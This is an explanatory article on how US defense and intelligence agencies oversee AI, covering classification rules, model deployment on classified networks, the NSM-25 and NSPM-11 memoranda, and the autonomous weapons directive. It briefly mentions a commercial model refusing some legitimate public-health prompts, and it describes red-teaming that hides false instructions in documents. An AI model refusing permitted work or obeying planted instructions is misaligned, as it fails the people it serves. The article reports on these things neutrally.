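# Safety and oversight of AI in defense and intelligence agencies

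## What counts as national security AI and how secrecy works

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence to sort satellite pictures, translate intercepted messages, plan supplies, write software and suggest targets. Since about 2024, a growing share of this work has run on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the most capable available. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build them mainly for civilian customers. Oversight of that use consists of the rules agencies must follow, the tests they run before relying on a system, and the checks that legislatures, inspectors, courts and the press can make from outside. Much of this is public when a civilian ministry buys a chatbot, but defense and intelligence agencies keep a large part of it secret. In the United States, they also work under separate rules. The US government still publishes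 more than most, so much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from the United States.

### The legal line

The rules for an AI tool in the US government depend on whether the computer system it belongs to is a "national security system", a term Congress defined in section 3552(b)(6) of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. The definition covers any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other body runs on its behalf, if the system meets at least one of six conditions. Five of the conditions concern the system's mission, and the last concerns secrecy. *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003), written for the government's standards institute, NIST, turned the conditions into a checklist.

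Two hypothetical systems illustrate the test: a chatbot that answers employees' pay questions on an unclassified network, and a program that ranks possible targets for a military headquarters.

| Condition | Payroll chatbot | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Involves intelligence activities | No | Yes, if it draws on intelligence such as drone footage |
| Involves code-making or code-breaking for national security | No | Only if it uses intercepted signals |
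| Involves command and control of military forces | No | Yes |
| Involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon | No | Depends on how closely it is tied to the weapon |
| Is critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission | No: the law exempts routine business uses, payroll included | Very probably |
| Is under the procedures for classified information at all times | No | Usually |

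The payroll exemption applies only to the fifth condition. If the Pentagon (the US Defense Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) moved the same chatbot onto a Secret network, the chatbot would become part of a national security system under the sixth condition. The targeting aid would still meet the definition even if it used only commercial satellite images, because it would still help a commander direct forces.

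Under Barker's guideline, each agency head appoints an official to decide which of the agency's systems qualify as national security systems. A manager of a military or intelligence mission can also declare an existing system critical to that mission, and the label lapses when the mission ends. Disputes over these decisions go to the White House budget office and to the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security rules for these systems. This process suits a system with a fixed function, but the guideline's checklist gives little help with a general-purpose chatbot, which may draft both a leave request and part of an operational plan on the same day.

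Under section 3553 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the budget office and the Department of Homeland Security lose most of their information-security powers over a system once it counts as a national security system, though oversight of compliance and a yearly report to Congress remain. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump also ordered a separate policy for AI in national security systems.

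### Classification, clearances and need-to-know

Officials classify information by the harm its release could do. In the United States, information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. No level ranks above Top Secret, but access to some Top Secret information is restricted further. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that agencies keep in separate compartments, usually to protect a source or a method of collection. Special access programs add restrictions around a particular project, such as a new weapon.

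A security clearance means that the government has investigated a person's background and judged that it can trust them with material up to a given level. To see particular information at that level, the person must also have a "need to know" it for their work. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance may therefore test a model for one program and never learn that a second program found a serious fault in the same model. For safety work, this secrecy among insiders may matter as much as secrecy toward the public.

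Companies need clearances too. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon's security agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon uses a parallel scale of "impact levels" for cloud computing. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers material up to Secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026) says Level 7 covers "highly restricted data".

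### How a commercial model gets inside

A classified network has no connection to the public internet and admits only cleared users, so an officer using one cannot reach a company's ordinary chatbot service. Instead, the developer supplies a copy of the trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers plus the software that runs it. A cloud provider or defense contractor then hosts the copy on machines inside the secure environment.

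The fullest public description of how the Pentagon approves an AI model for operational use comes from a lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon barred it as a supplier in a dispute over contract limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's August 2026 account of the facts, Anthropic gives its model, Claude, to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises, before anyone approves the model for operational use. The approved model is static. It does not learn from its users or change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off, or patch it like ordinary software. Any improvement requires a whole new model, which goes through the tests again.

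The logs also stay on the classified network, so Anthropic cannot read the prompts that Pentagon users type. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the company cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. A developer can watch for misuse and malfunction across many conversations in the civilian market, but on a classified network it depends on the customer to report what went wrong. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described an April 2026 letter in which more than 580 Google employees opposed classified military work and said that Google could not monitor the use of its AI on networks cut off from the outside.

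It is uncertain how well Anthropic's case represents the others. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, noted that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary across Pentagon workspaces.

Making a commercial AI model available on military systems can take months. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) cites people familiar with the dispute who said the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful replacement onto its classified networks. Unclassified systems can also be slow. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product on February 9, but staff could use it only from August 31, after what Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) described as months of security testing. These delays matter for safety because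 a published evaluation of a company's newest model may reveal little about the older or specially adapted version that soldiers and analysts are using.

### Testing terms

Test and evaluation means checking that a system works as required and is fit for its use. Official texts often expand the phrase to "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. Claude's evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its behavior with a baseline and with human answers.

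In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave so they can find its faults before an enemy or a user does. A red team might hide false instructions in a document and see whether a model follows them when it summarizes the document.

Developers train commercial AI models to refuse some requests in order to prevent harm, but this training can also interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to adjust the service. Tests for military or intelligence use therefore have to check whether a model refuses proper requests as well as whether it complies with improper ones.

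### The main American agencies

The Pentagon is the largest of the organizations involved, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office buys AI for the department and sets its AI standards, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Its director is also the "national manager" for the security of all national security systems, a role the president restated in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. The agency's AI Security Center works with developers to protect their models. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and supplies commercial cloud services to other agencies. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence community, the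 group of agencies that includes the NSA and CIA. The Energy Department's laboratories, some of which design American nuclear weapons, contribute supercomputers and scientific staff.

### What is known to be in use

Outsiders have no full list of national security AI systems. NSPM-12 requires each agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it yearly and make it available to the NSA's director, but the inventory only has to count the systems and need not mention AI. The information below comes from announcements, court papers and reporting.

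In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts, which Bowden (2025) described as two-year deals, were for building prototypes. The office mentioned AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, for a "variety of mission areas", but gave few other specifics (Fortune, 2025).

Defense and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic was a party to the case, but its opponent in the dispute, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, later said much the same when he called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher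 and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. An agreement does not mean that a company already has a working system on these networks. Reflection, for example, had yet to release any model publicly, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the defense secretary that July.

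The best documented of these deployments is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for everyday work. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. All three are cleared for Level 5, which limits them to unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). A lesser-known tool, CamoGPT, can process classified material on SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from the Special Operations Association of America.

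The deployment closest to the use of force is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors and helps military staff find and select targets. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that Maven had stopped using Anthropic's models months earlier, and that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had now done the same. According to Vincent, Michael compared the replacements, ChatGPT and Grok, by speed and user preference but gave no error rates.

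Much less is public about the intelligence agencies. According to April 2026 news reports that the court cited, the NSA was starting to deploy Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking capabilities, while the Pentagon's ban on the company was still in effect.

### Kinds of evidence

Presidential memoranda and agency directives are the firmest evidence of what officials must do, but they are poor evidence that officials have complied, since officials may miss the deadlines an order sets. Part of an order may also be secret. In NSPM-11, for example, the White House called for a classified annex within 90 days.

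A contract can show what a supplier has permitted and what the government has promised, but when the text is secret, outsiders have only the press release. According to Warren, as of July 2026 the Pentagon had told Congress and the public almost nothing about the eight agreements except that they allowed all "lawful operational use". Even the full text would show only which uses are permitted, and actual use could be far narrower or break the terms.

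Audits give a closer view of what agencies actually do, because inspectors general and congressional auditors can read internal files and question staff. But audits cover only the programs auditors choose, often a year or more after the events, and the public version may omit the classified findings.

Court records have been unexpectedly informative. Parties make statements under penalty of perjury, and the other side has strong reason to challenge them. The judge in the Anthropic case called the company's evidence on access "unrebutted", meaning the government offered nothing against it, but she did not inspect a classified network. Parties also present only the facts they need for their argument, and Anthropic needed to show that it had no control over deployed models.

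Leaks can reveal information officials would not volunteer, but the leaker chooses what to pass on and readers can seldom check it. In March 2026 the news site The Information published what it presented as an internal memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater". The memo is evidence of a rival's opinion, but not of how OpenAI's models behave on a classified network.

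Officials' remarks are the most current source and probably the least exact. Michael gave his 90 percent figure without indicating what he was counting. In May 2026 the Department of War reported that GenAI.mil users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Four months later an official with access to the portal complained anonymously to Vincent of being unable to build agents there at all. The official may have had different permissions from those users, or the official and the department may have meant different things by "agent". Public information is not enough to determine which.

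## Presidential directives and agency rules in the United States

Two presidents have issued general orders on AI in national security. President Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, and President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Biden's order came with a detailed public rulebook for agencies. Trump's order canceled the rulebook and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy.

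### The 2024 rulebook

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed agencies to adopt AI faster and control its risks. The Pentagon and the intelligence community had to propose ways to speed up purchases and approvals. Each agency that used AI in a national security system had to have a chief AI officer and list its riskiest uses every year. A classified annex covered other matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

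The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applied wherever AI formed part of a national security system, and it covered existing tools as well as new ones. AI in autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's weapons directive. The Framework barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

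- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, religion or disability;
- infer a person's emotions from data about them, unless there was a lawful and justified reason;
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
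- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

All of these bans except the immigration and nuclear ones had qualifiers that narrowed them. The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful. An agency could still use AI to estimate casualties if it met the conditions, and it could track a protester if it also had another reason to do so.

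Agencies could use AI for "high-impact" purposes if they added safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to security, rights or safety. The White House presumed that several uses were high-impact, including identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and working with sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials. The presumption also covered running malicious software that could rewrite its own code or spread without human oversight. AI was banned from making the final decision on a person's immigration status, but it could strongly influence that decision if the agency followed the rules for high-impact uses.

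Under the Framework, an intelligence agency that wanted to use a model to flag possible terrorists first had to record the tool's purpose, expected benefits and likely failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If a commercial developer would not share its training data, the agency had to obtain a description of the data. The agency then had to test the tool in realistic conditions and, "to the extent practicable", have it evaluated by people who had not helped develop it. It also had to check whether accuracy differed between demographic groups, train operators not to trust the tool too readily, and decide who would be accountable for decisions made with it. After launch, the agency had to keep monitoring the tool and have people review it periodically. The agency was not supposed to use the tool unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

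Agencies also had to tell government employees when AI informed a decision against them, such as a dismissal or the loss of access to classified information, and offer them a human review where practicable.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the required practices for a particular tool, but not the bans. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The head of the department and the president's national security adviser had to be notified within three days. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

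Each agency had to send its yearly inventory of high-impact uses to the national security adviser, but did not have to publish it. Each also needed an AI governance board that included legal, privacy and cybersecurity officials. Oversight officials, usually those responsible for privacy and civil liberties, had to report at least once a year and keep their reports unclassified as far as possible. Agencies also had to give staff a protected way to raise concerns.

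All of this supervision took place inside the executive branch. The chief AI officer had the awkward job of promoting AI and removing barriers to its use while also enforcing the rules and deciding on waivers. Outsiders could not sue over a breach, because the White House stated that the Framework created no enforceable rights. Trump included the same disclaimer in NSPM-11.

Agencies had 180 days to start following the high-impact practices, until about April 22, 2025. By then Trump had been president for three months.

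### NSPM-11, clause by clause

In NSPM-11, the White House blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and dependence on single vendors, and set out a policy with four pillars.

The first pillar, adoption, requires agencies to find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" and give their staff the most advanced frontier models without delay. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes both this push for speed and the order's other main demand, that agencies guard the models and their data centers from foreign adversaries.

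Adaptation means agencies should normally take commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fit it to the task. They may customize a model or build their own when security or the mission rules out a commercial product. They should share the result with other agencies where possible.

Assurance requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within the law. Agencies must test them and protect them from attack. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can switch off, degrade or materially change a system that missions depend on unless the government knows and approves.

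The accountability pillar bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

The White House defined the four technical qualities in the assurance pillar:

| Quality | Definition, in brief | Example: a model that translates intercepted calls |
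|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It translates clear speech in its intended languages correctly |
| Robustness | Keeps its performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | It still copes with a bad line or an unfamiliar dialect |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior toward given objectives | Told to flag only threats of violence, it does so |
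| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it as needed | Supervisors notice mistranslations and can withdraw it |

These definitions set no minimum scores. Under NSPM-11, an agency could call the translator reliable at 90 percent accuracy or demand 99 percent. The definitions also leave open who should be able to correct a system. Since commercial suppliers cannot see or change their models on many classified networks, the job falls mainly to the agency that uses the model. An official might also see a model's refusal of a lawful order as a failure of steerability, even if its developer sees it as a safeguard working as intended.

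The Biden White House's NSM-25 defines both "AI security" (protecting systems from attack and theft) and "AI safety" (preventing harm from misuse, accidents and unintended behavior). NSPM-11 defines AI security but not AI safety. It still requires reliability and control, which are a large part of safety, but it says much less than NSM-25 about the people who might be harmed by a system that works as intended.

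Most of NSPM-11's orders have deadlines of 90 or 120 days:

| Due in 2026 | Product or action | Main bodies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Updated directive on autonomous weapons, with yearly reviews afterward | Pentagon |
| September 3 | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office (OMB) |
| September 3 | Classified annex | None named |
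| September 3 | Plan for access to advanced computing, including a test range for national security AI | President's science adviser and OMB |
| October 3 | Purchasing rules that bring in the newest models quickly from several vendors | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence and agencies with intelligence units |
| October 3 | Security partnerships with willing AI companies | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence and NSA |
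| October 3 | Start of shared exchanges for data and models | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence and NSA |
| October 3 | First steps toward a reserve of AI experts from outside government | Office of Personnel Management |
| October 3 | Training curriculum for national security staff | Pentagon and Director of National Intelligence |
| October 3 | Joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence and NSA |
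| October 3 | Standard methods for test and evaluation | Pentagon, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence |

Other orders have no deadline. Agencies must use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and prioritize research on the four technical qualities. The Energy Department must develop AI for national security missions through its Genesis Mission. Intelligence agencies must prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that poses a threat, and the State Department must work out how to share the findings with allies. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows.

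Once officials issue the guidance that NSPM-11 calls for, agencies must bring all their AI rules into line with the memorandum and review them every year. A late governance policy could therefore delay the agencies' updates.

### What carried over

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the Framework. The table compares the 2024 safeguards with the public text of NSPM-11. "None" means that the public text has no counterpart, though the classified annex or the governance policy could contain one.

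| Safeguard in 2024 | Counterpart in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Nine banned uses | Partial: bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Human role in nuclear decisions | None specific to nuclear weapons |
| Special category for high-impact uses | None |
| Written assessment of risks and benefits | None |
| Testing before use | Yes, in general terms, with standard methods to follow |
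| Evaluation by people outside the development team | None |
| Checks for unequal accuracy between groups | None |
| Training for operators | Yes, through the new curriculum |
| Human accountability | Yes, through commanders and agency heads |
| Notice and human review for affected employees | None |
| Limits on waivers, with a published count | None for AI uses; waivers exist only for contract terminations |
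| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses | None |
| Chief AI officers and governance boards | None |
| Yearly reports by oversight officials | None |
| Whistleblower protections | None |

The main additions are a ban on supplier shut-offs, contract terminations, an AI test range and a reserve of outside experts. The White House also added a yearly review of the weapons directive.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw policy on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he points to the principle that humans in the chain of command stay responsible for AI, which was also central to NSM-25. Both presidents also wanted faster purchases. But the new memo has no counterpart to most of the mechanisms in NSM-25 that would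 let an inspector or a privacy officer check whether a commander had met that responsibility.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a larger change in testing. Nguyen writes in the same article that Biden's approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, while Trump's brings testing in-house and makes assurance a contract term. The contrast is weaker for tools that agencies use themselves, because under NSM-25 the White House already left each national security agency to evaluate the AI it planned to use. The civilian institute tested models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For the agencies' own tools, the order for one standard set of test methods is new.

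### The exemption from the civilian rules

Civilian agencies work under M-25-21, the 2025 OMB memorandum that replaced Biden's civilian AI rules. They must still follow minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies that waive a practice must publish the waiver with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

OMB's memorandum on AI adoption and governance exempts AI in national security systems because other policies govern it, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, has the same exemption. The exclusion from agencies' AI inventories is broader. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) leaves out both AI in national security systems and any AI used within the intelligence community.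 An intelligence agency therefore need not list even a payroll chatbot that falls outside the legal definition of a national security system.

Before June 2026, the exemption moved an AI tool from the civilian memorandum's rules to the Framework's. The Biden White House had stated in the Framework that every federal use of AI would come under one or the other. Trump rescinded the Framework but left the exemption in place. Constitutional limits, privacy laws, cybersecurity standards and the weapons directive still apply, but no public, government-wide document now sets out what an agency must do before it uses high-impact AI in a national security system.

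The governance policy that Trump ordered is supposed to fill this gap. NSPM-11 says the policy should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The officials who write the policy will decide how much consistency is appropriate. They could copy the civilian testing and oversight requirements but keep waivers secret, or conclude that few civilian rules suit military work. NSM-25 had a similar qualification, but it also ordered the White House to make the Framework public as far as feasible and appropriate. NSPM-11 does not order publication of the new policy.

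### Which ordered documents have appeared

The governance policy was due on September 3, 2026. Three months later, there was no public trace of it.

The delay may be due to Trump's reorganization of the Committee on National Security Systems in NSPM-12, a week after he told it to help write the policy. The White House gave the committee until mid-July to revise its operating procedures, until mid-August to issue a plan for the coming year and until September 10 to review all its existing policies. Its four members represent the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the NSA, and three of them take part through their chief information officers. The group is well placed to write security rules. None of its members is a privacy or civil-liberties official, though the attorney general may recommend an adviser.

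Agencies might also have received the policy without the public knowing. Under NSPM-12, the committee's guidance goes on a portal that owners and operators of national security systems can reach on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks.

The classified annex was due on the same day, and there is no public sign of it either. Because it would be secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it exists, or whether it tightens the public rules or makes exceptions to them.

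The joint risk strategy and the standard test methods were due for White House review on October 3. NSPM-11 sets no time limit for that review, and the test methods will become public only "where appropriate". Officials could therefore have met the deadline without publishing either document, and it is unclear whether they met it.

The Pentagon did issue another AI rule during this period, one that NSPM-11 had not specifically called for. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development on August 31, and it took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Under NSPM-12, whoever holds Davies's post also represents the Pentagon on the committee that must produce the governance policy.

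### The agencies' own rules

The intelligence community's main internal rule on AI is Intelligence Community Directive 505, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) signed on January 17, 2025, three days before Biden left office. Under ODNI's *ICD 505*, each intelligence agency's chief AI officer oversees and coordinates its AI work, and a council of these officers discusses risk management and shares oversight methods. The Trump administration kept the directive but amended it to reflect executive orders of January 20, 2025, including one against diversity programs, according to ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

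ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed Directive 505 in April 2026, but the directive's status since NSPM-11 is uncertain. NSM-25 had required ODNI to issue AI guidance for the intelligence agencies, so officials could treat Directive 505 as "associated guidance" that ceased to apply when NSM-25 did. The more natural reading is that the directive remains in force until ODNI updates it, because NSPM-11 separately orders agencies to revise their existing policies.

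Congress put some of these duties into law, so they would remain even if a president revoked the directive by memorandum. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, each intelligence agency must have a chief AI officer, and the intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards based on risk. The law also calls for policies on outside companies' tools and on tracking linked systems when a model changes.

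The intelligence community also has six ethical principles for AI, published in 2020. MeriTalk's *ODNI Released AI Principles Framework for IC* lists them as respect for the law, transparency and accountability, objectivity and equity, human-centered use, security and resilience, and reliance on science. The principles are general norms and do not override laws or orders. The accompanying ethics framework is a guide for staff who buy, build or use AI.

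A listing on an official website is weak evidence that a rule is still in force. In July 2026, the intelligence community's page for its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* still listed Biden's 2024 Framework, which Trump had rescinded a month earlier. It also listed the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, but ODNI's page for those principles is now on an archived site that ODNI no longer updates.

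The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" included being able to disengage or switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways, which is close to what NSPM-11 calls controllability. "Equitable" meant taking steps to minimize unintended bias, and it has no clear equivalent in NSPM-11. The Biden White House's 2024 Framework encouraged agencies to draw on the Pentagon's plan for putting responsible AI into practice. NSPM-11 does not mention the 2020 principles, and it is unclear how much weight the Pentagon now gives them.

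The Department of War set out its newer priorities in a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", which predicted that AI would redefine military affairs within a decade. NSPM-11 did not cancel the strategy, which fits its demand for rapid adoption. The department must still check the strategy, like its other AI policies, against NSPM-11.

### Speed and the lost limits

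The White House argued in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left soldiers dependent on a single vendor. The first complaint has some merit, because agencies had to review each existing or planned use of AI to decide whether it was high-impact. That is manageable for a program that only counts aircraft in satellite pictures. But a general-purpose chatbot may have hundreds of uses in a single headquarters, and a cautious official could delay all of them to avoid misjudging one.

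But NSPM-11 does not name a project that the old rules delayed. The Pentagon signed its 2025 contracts with frontier developers and its May 2026 agreements for classified networks while NSM-25 was still formally in force. ChatGPT was slow to arrive on GenAI.mil, but nearly three months of the wait came after Trump had rescinded NSM-25, and NSPM-11 also requires security testing. Adoption might have been faster without the Framework, but these cases do not show that it was the main obstacle.

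The complaint about single vendors has weaker support in the text of NSM-25. The Biden White House asked for purchasing rules that would encourage wide participation and let inexperienced companies compete. The Pentagon did come to depend heavily on Anthropic, but NSM-25 did not require this.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC objects that Trump replaced a framework of concrete steps with only general promises. EPIC also criticizes NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens in the United States.

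A presidential memorandum cannot take away constitutional rights, so this wording does not by itself permit unlawful surveillance of noncitizens. Several of the old bans also added little to existing law. The more serious losses are rules that went further, such as the ban on inferring someone's religion or politics from biometrics alone. There may now be no general AI rule against this practice, although other laws could still prevent it. NSPM-11's ban on "unlawful surveillance" does not settle such cases. As Nguyen and Horowitz note, the memorandum does not specify whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

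Supporters and some outside analysts view the change more favorably. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* argues that critics overlook the larger aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI while protecting its technology. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees NSPM-11 and EO 14409, issued three days earlier, as a turn toward caution after Trump first gave AI companies a free hand. Klare and EPIC could both be right, because a government can watch AI companies more closely while placing fewer public limits on its own use of their products.

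The public text supports the civil-liberties argument better than the argument about speed, because particular duties disappeared, while the claim that the rules slowed agencies rests mostly on assertion. It is harder to say how much protection people lost in practice, which depends on whether agencies followed the Framework after April 2025. If they did, its removal ended real checks on high-impact AI. If they largely ignored it under a president who disliked it, the rules did little to slow them and protected no one. The inventories and waiver records would help to settle this, but agencies sent the inventories to the White House.

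The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules. Horowitz also wants Congress to watch national security uses of AI closely, but doubts that parts of the administration would feel bound by rules Congress sets. But a law would be harder to remove than the Framework, which a later president canceled in one sentence.

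## Review of autonomous weapons before they are built and fielded

The Pentagon has had separate rules for weapons that choose their own targets since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered an update to the directive but did not cancel it in the meantime.

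As Lawfare explained, the directive only sets out which systems need extra review before development. It does not ban any type of weapon. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to support the reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

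The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A weapon that a supervisor can stop still counts as autonomous if it does not need the supervisor's input to fire. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used "human operator". Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 text defines an operator as a person.

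A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still perform many tasks itself, such as finding possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering toward the target.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how narrowly the operator chooses its targets. A missile that an operator sends against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific target group. A missile that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because that category is too broad to count as a specific target group.

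The rules cover both lethal and non-lethal force, but not cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines or any system that is not a weapon system.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

A human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person's approval for each attack, and "on the loop" if the person only supervises and can step in. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and its review procedure exists so that officials can approve weapons that attack without further human input. Many people believe the directive does require one, and a Pentagon official made this claim in June 2026 in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If the directive had already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic's contract limit on them would have been largely redundant.

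The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A commander might exercise that judgment entirely before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input. Trained operators must also have controls they can readily understand, accurate information on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

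A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons recalled in War on the Rocks that many colleagues had mistakenly believed the 2012 version prohibited such weapons, while some outside advocates seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

### Testing and the two reviews

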